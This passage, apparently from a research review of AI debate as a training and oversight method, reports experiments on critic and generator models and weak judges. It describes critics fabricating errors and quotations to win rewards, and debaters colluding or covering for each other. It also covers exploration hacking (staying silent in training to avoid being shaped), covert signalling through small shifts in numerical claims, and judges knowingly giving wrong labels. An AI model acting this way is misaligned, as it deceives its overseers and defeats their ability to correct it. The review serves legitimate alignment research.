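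The arguments themselves were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. Its valid objections were mostly about copying mistakes. When the generator could reply, it used capital letters and made accusations of its own, but the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics.

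### When rewards and instructions conflict

In most runs, the critic was prompted to be an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions and objects only to errors that matter. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against every solution.

The reward explains the change, because a quibble that wins one vote in eight earns the critic 0.125, while conceding that a right answer is right might earn it nothing. Some of its quibbles were about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. They rarely won a majority, but the critic didn't need a majority to earn a reward.

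The team also tested whether the reward could override harmful instructions. It told the generator to hide a mistake that would make its final answer wrong. At first the generator tried, sometimes clumsily, writing that it was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught it to ignore the instruction, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was probably an easier way to earn the reward than defending a deliberate error.

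In one version with the weakened judge, the critic was also instructed to cause the wrong verdict. When the generator was wrong, the critic had to argue that it was right, so on those problems the two were instructed to cover for each other. The generator still reached about the same accuracy as in ordinary debate, but the critic kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge's verdicts were worse.

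This is some evidence that opposed rewards can stop collusion that comes only from prompts. The team calls the test relatively mild and leaves models that have learned misaligned behaviour to future work.

### Remedies that failed

The team tried two remedies without a critic. In the first, the judge chose the better of two solutions. The generator exploited this judge faster than one that evaluated a single solution, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In the second, the generator had to divide its solution into short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format took effort away from the mathematics.

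In preliminary experiments, debates that allowed draws or used a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. The team concludes that the critic has to learn alongside the generator.

It also found that the generator's reward on new problems stayed closer to its reward on training problems when a judge supplied the reward than when an answer key did. This helps explain why exploitation is so persistent. Tricks that fool a judge seem to work on many problems, while a mathematical technique may help with only a few, so a generator can learn a trick from a small number of problems and use it on many others.

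### Critics that exploit the judge

Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. They think the critic has an advantage because it can tailor its argument to the solution, while the generator must prepare for any objection. They are willing to let a critic lie, as a defence lawyer may argue for a guilty client, as long as the generator's answers improve. But they had hoped for better arguments than the critic gave, which used capital letters and claimed a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

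The limit stopped the collapse, but some errors are too subtle to explain in 150 words. Another test suggests that the judge was also limiting the critic. The team trained the critic on correct answers in two ways. It learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. It seems the critic could recognise many mistakes that it couldn't get the judge to accept.

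Wells and colleagues (2026) ran similar training with smaller models and had more trouble with the critic. Their generator and critic were both Qwen3-30B, and the weaker of their two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. With that judge, the generator became more accurate than one trained without a critic, but the critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a longer version, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last turn, when the generator could no longer reply.

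Accuracy could rise while the judge got worse because a judge that accepts, say, 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones still gives right answers more reward on average. A critic that gets nearly everything rejected therefore slows learning without necessarily teaching the generator anything false.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton's team thinks the two experiments differ partly because Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems and had a short limit on its reasoning. Wells and colleagues' illustrated results also come from a single random seed, so it's hard to say how often a critic would take over this way.

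Debate also takes more training steps to reach peak accuracy, and the two roles can interfere with each other when they share parameters. Giving them separate parameters would double the memory needed. The team tested only mathematics and measured only the final answer, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning counted as a success. On questions of taste or value, a judge might find it much harder to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

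### When a critic is worth having

Experiments without training can show whether a critic gives the judge useful information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. The stronger model wrote a solution and defended it, either alone or against a critic that was free to agree with the solution.

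They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its handling of right and wrong answers. F1 for right answers is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), F1 for wrong answers uses the same formula with TN in place of TP, and macro-F1 is their average. The judge in the coat example has F1 scores of 0.83 and 0.75, so its macro-F1 is 0.79.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's macro-F1 with a critic |
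|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Visual logic puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Visual logic puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

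The capability gap doesn't explain this pattern. On code, the critic helped in the pairing with the smallest gap in problem-solving and made no difference in the one with the largest. In all three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling solutions apart, and the judge did far less of its own checking after reading a critique.

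Where the critic helped, it lowered the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the rate of wrongly rejected answers about the same. False positives matter most in training because each one rewards a mistake. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. After adding mathematics problems in June 2026, they gave a different condition in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reporting that debate helps when the judge's capability is above a certain threshold. Whichever condition is right, a developer can test a critic and a judge on some problems with known answers before paying for a training run.

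AI judges may also need more help than people do to benefit from a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about little-known scientific developments. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The people had more room to improve because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Unlike the critics in Elasky and colleagues' study, these debaters had to defend an assigned side.

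In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied whether the critic has to be trained. They used selection as a stand-in for training because it takes less compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored all 2,500 pairs. Choosing the highest-scoring solutions imitates the pressure that training puts on a generator, and choosing the most damaging critiques imitates the pressure on a critic.

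Without a critic, stronger selection on coding problems raised the judge's scores but lowered accuracy. Adding ordinary critiques fixed this. Selecting the most damaging critiques made essentially no further difference to accuracy on code, visual puzzles or formal mathematical proofs. A rebuttal helped on the first two but hurt on proofs.

This appears to conflict with the DeepMind team's finding that a frozen critic didn't help. One possible reason is that a generator in training can learn, over thousands of problems, what a fixed critic tends to miss. Selecting among finished solutions to one question gives the generator no such chance, and Arcadia Alignment warns that its method can't detect tricks that carry over between questions. Its main analysis also covered only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit from a better critic.

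### Whether opposed rewards would stop deliberate collusion

Debate puts the generator's and critic's rewards in conflict, but the two models can still share an aim. In the earlier example, a generator secretly leaves work out to preserve its habit of refusing. A critic that shares this aim might lose 0.5 in reward by saying nothing. If preserving the habit matters more to the critic than that loss, staying quiet is the better choice for both models. Irving and colleagues raise a cruder possibility, in which a debater tampers with the software so that both sides win.

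Christiano's argument about training applies here too, because a critic that exposes the omission gets more reward than one that doesn't. The DeepMind experiment gives this argument some support. Its critic shared every parameter with the generator and often conceded at first, but it learned to attack the generator's work, so sharing parameters wasn't enough to make the two cooperate when cooperation reduced reward.

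But training can't reinforce an objection that the critic never makes. A critic that understood this could stay silent throughout training to keep from learning to object. Researchers call this strategy exploration hacking.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) argue that debate could limit the share of misaligned answers, provided that the models don't deliberately underperform in training. They treat this underperformance, called exploration hacking, as a central obstacle. A developer would need evidence that the models aren't passing up large rewards, and Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get robust evidence. One of their ideas is to keep one debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the fixed debater's reward barely falls, it was probably already playing its best. However, an opponent that refused to expose its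 partner would produce the same result, so this test alone couldn't rule out collusion.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that models which are already somewhat misaligned "could easily collude" to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that don't collude and train them so that collusion isn't rewarded. This makes debate better suited to preventing collusion than to stopping it once it has started. Brown, Kirch and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing existing collusion by telling debaters to lie and collude on certain topics. They found that training corrected the debaters more slowly on those topics, though apparently not because the collusion worked.

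Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has several ways to win, so even in a debate that ends in the right verdict, it can choose the one that also serves another aim. In their mathematical model, a debater shifts its numerical claims by amounts too small to change the outcome. Each claim reveals very little about a hidden fact, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for discrepancies that persist across rounds. They haven't tested language models, and their result concerns what a transcript reveals to the judge. Two colluding models could in principle use the same freedom to signal to each other.

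The opposed rewards give the judge no incentive to be honest, because it receives neither r nor 1 − r. The Claude judges in Lynch and colleagues' study sometimes recognised the correct label and gave the wrong one anyway, and a critic's objection would have given them no new information. But objections would help the developer check the judge, because people could review a sample of the cases in which it overruled a specific claim of error. This is much quicker than searching every accepted answer for faults. If the critic shares the judge's aim, it will raise no objections to review. An unrelated critic would be less likely to share that aim, but the DeepMind team's failed runs with frozen critics suggest that the developer would have to train that critic as well.
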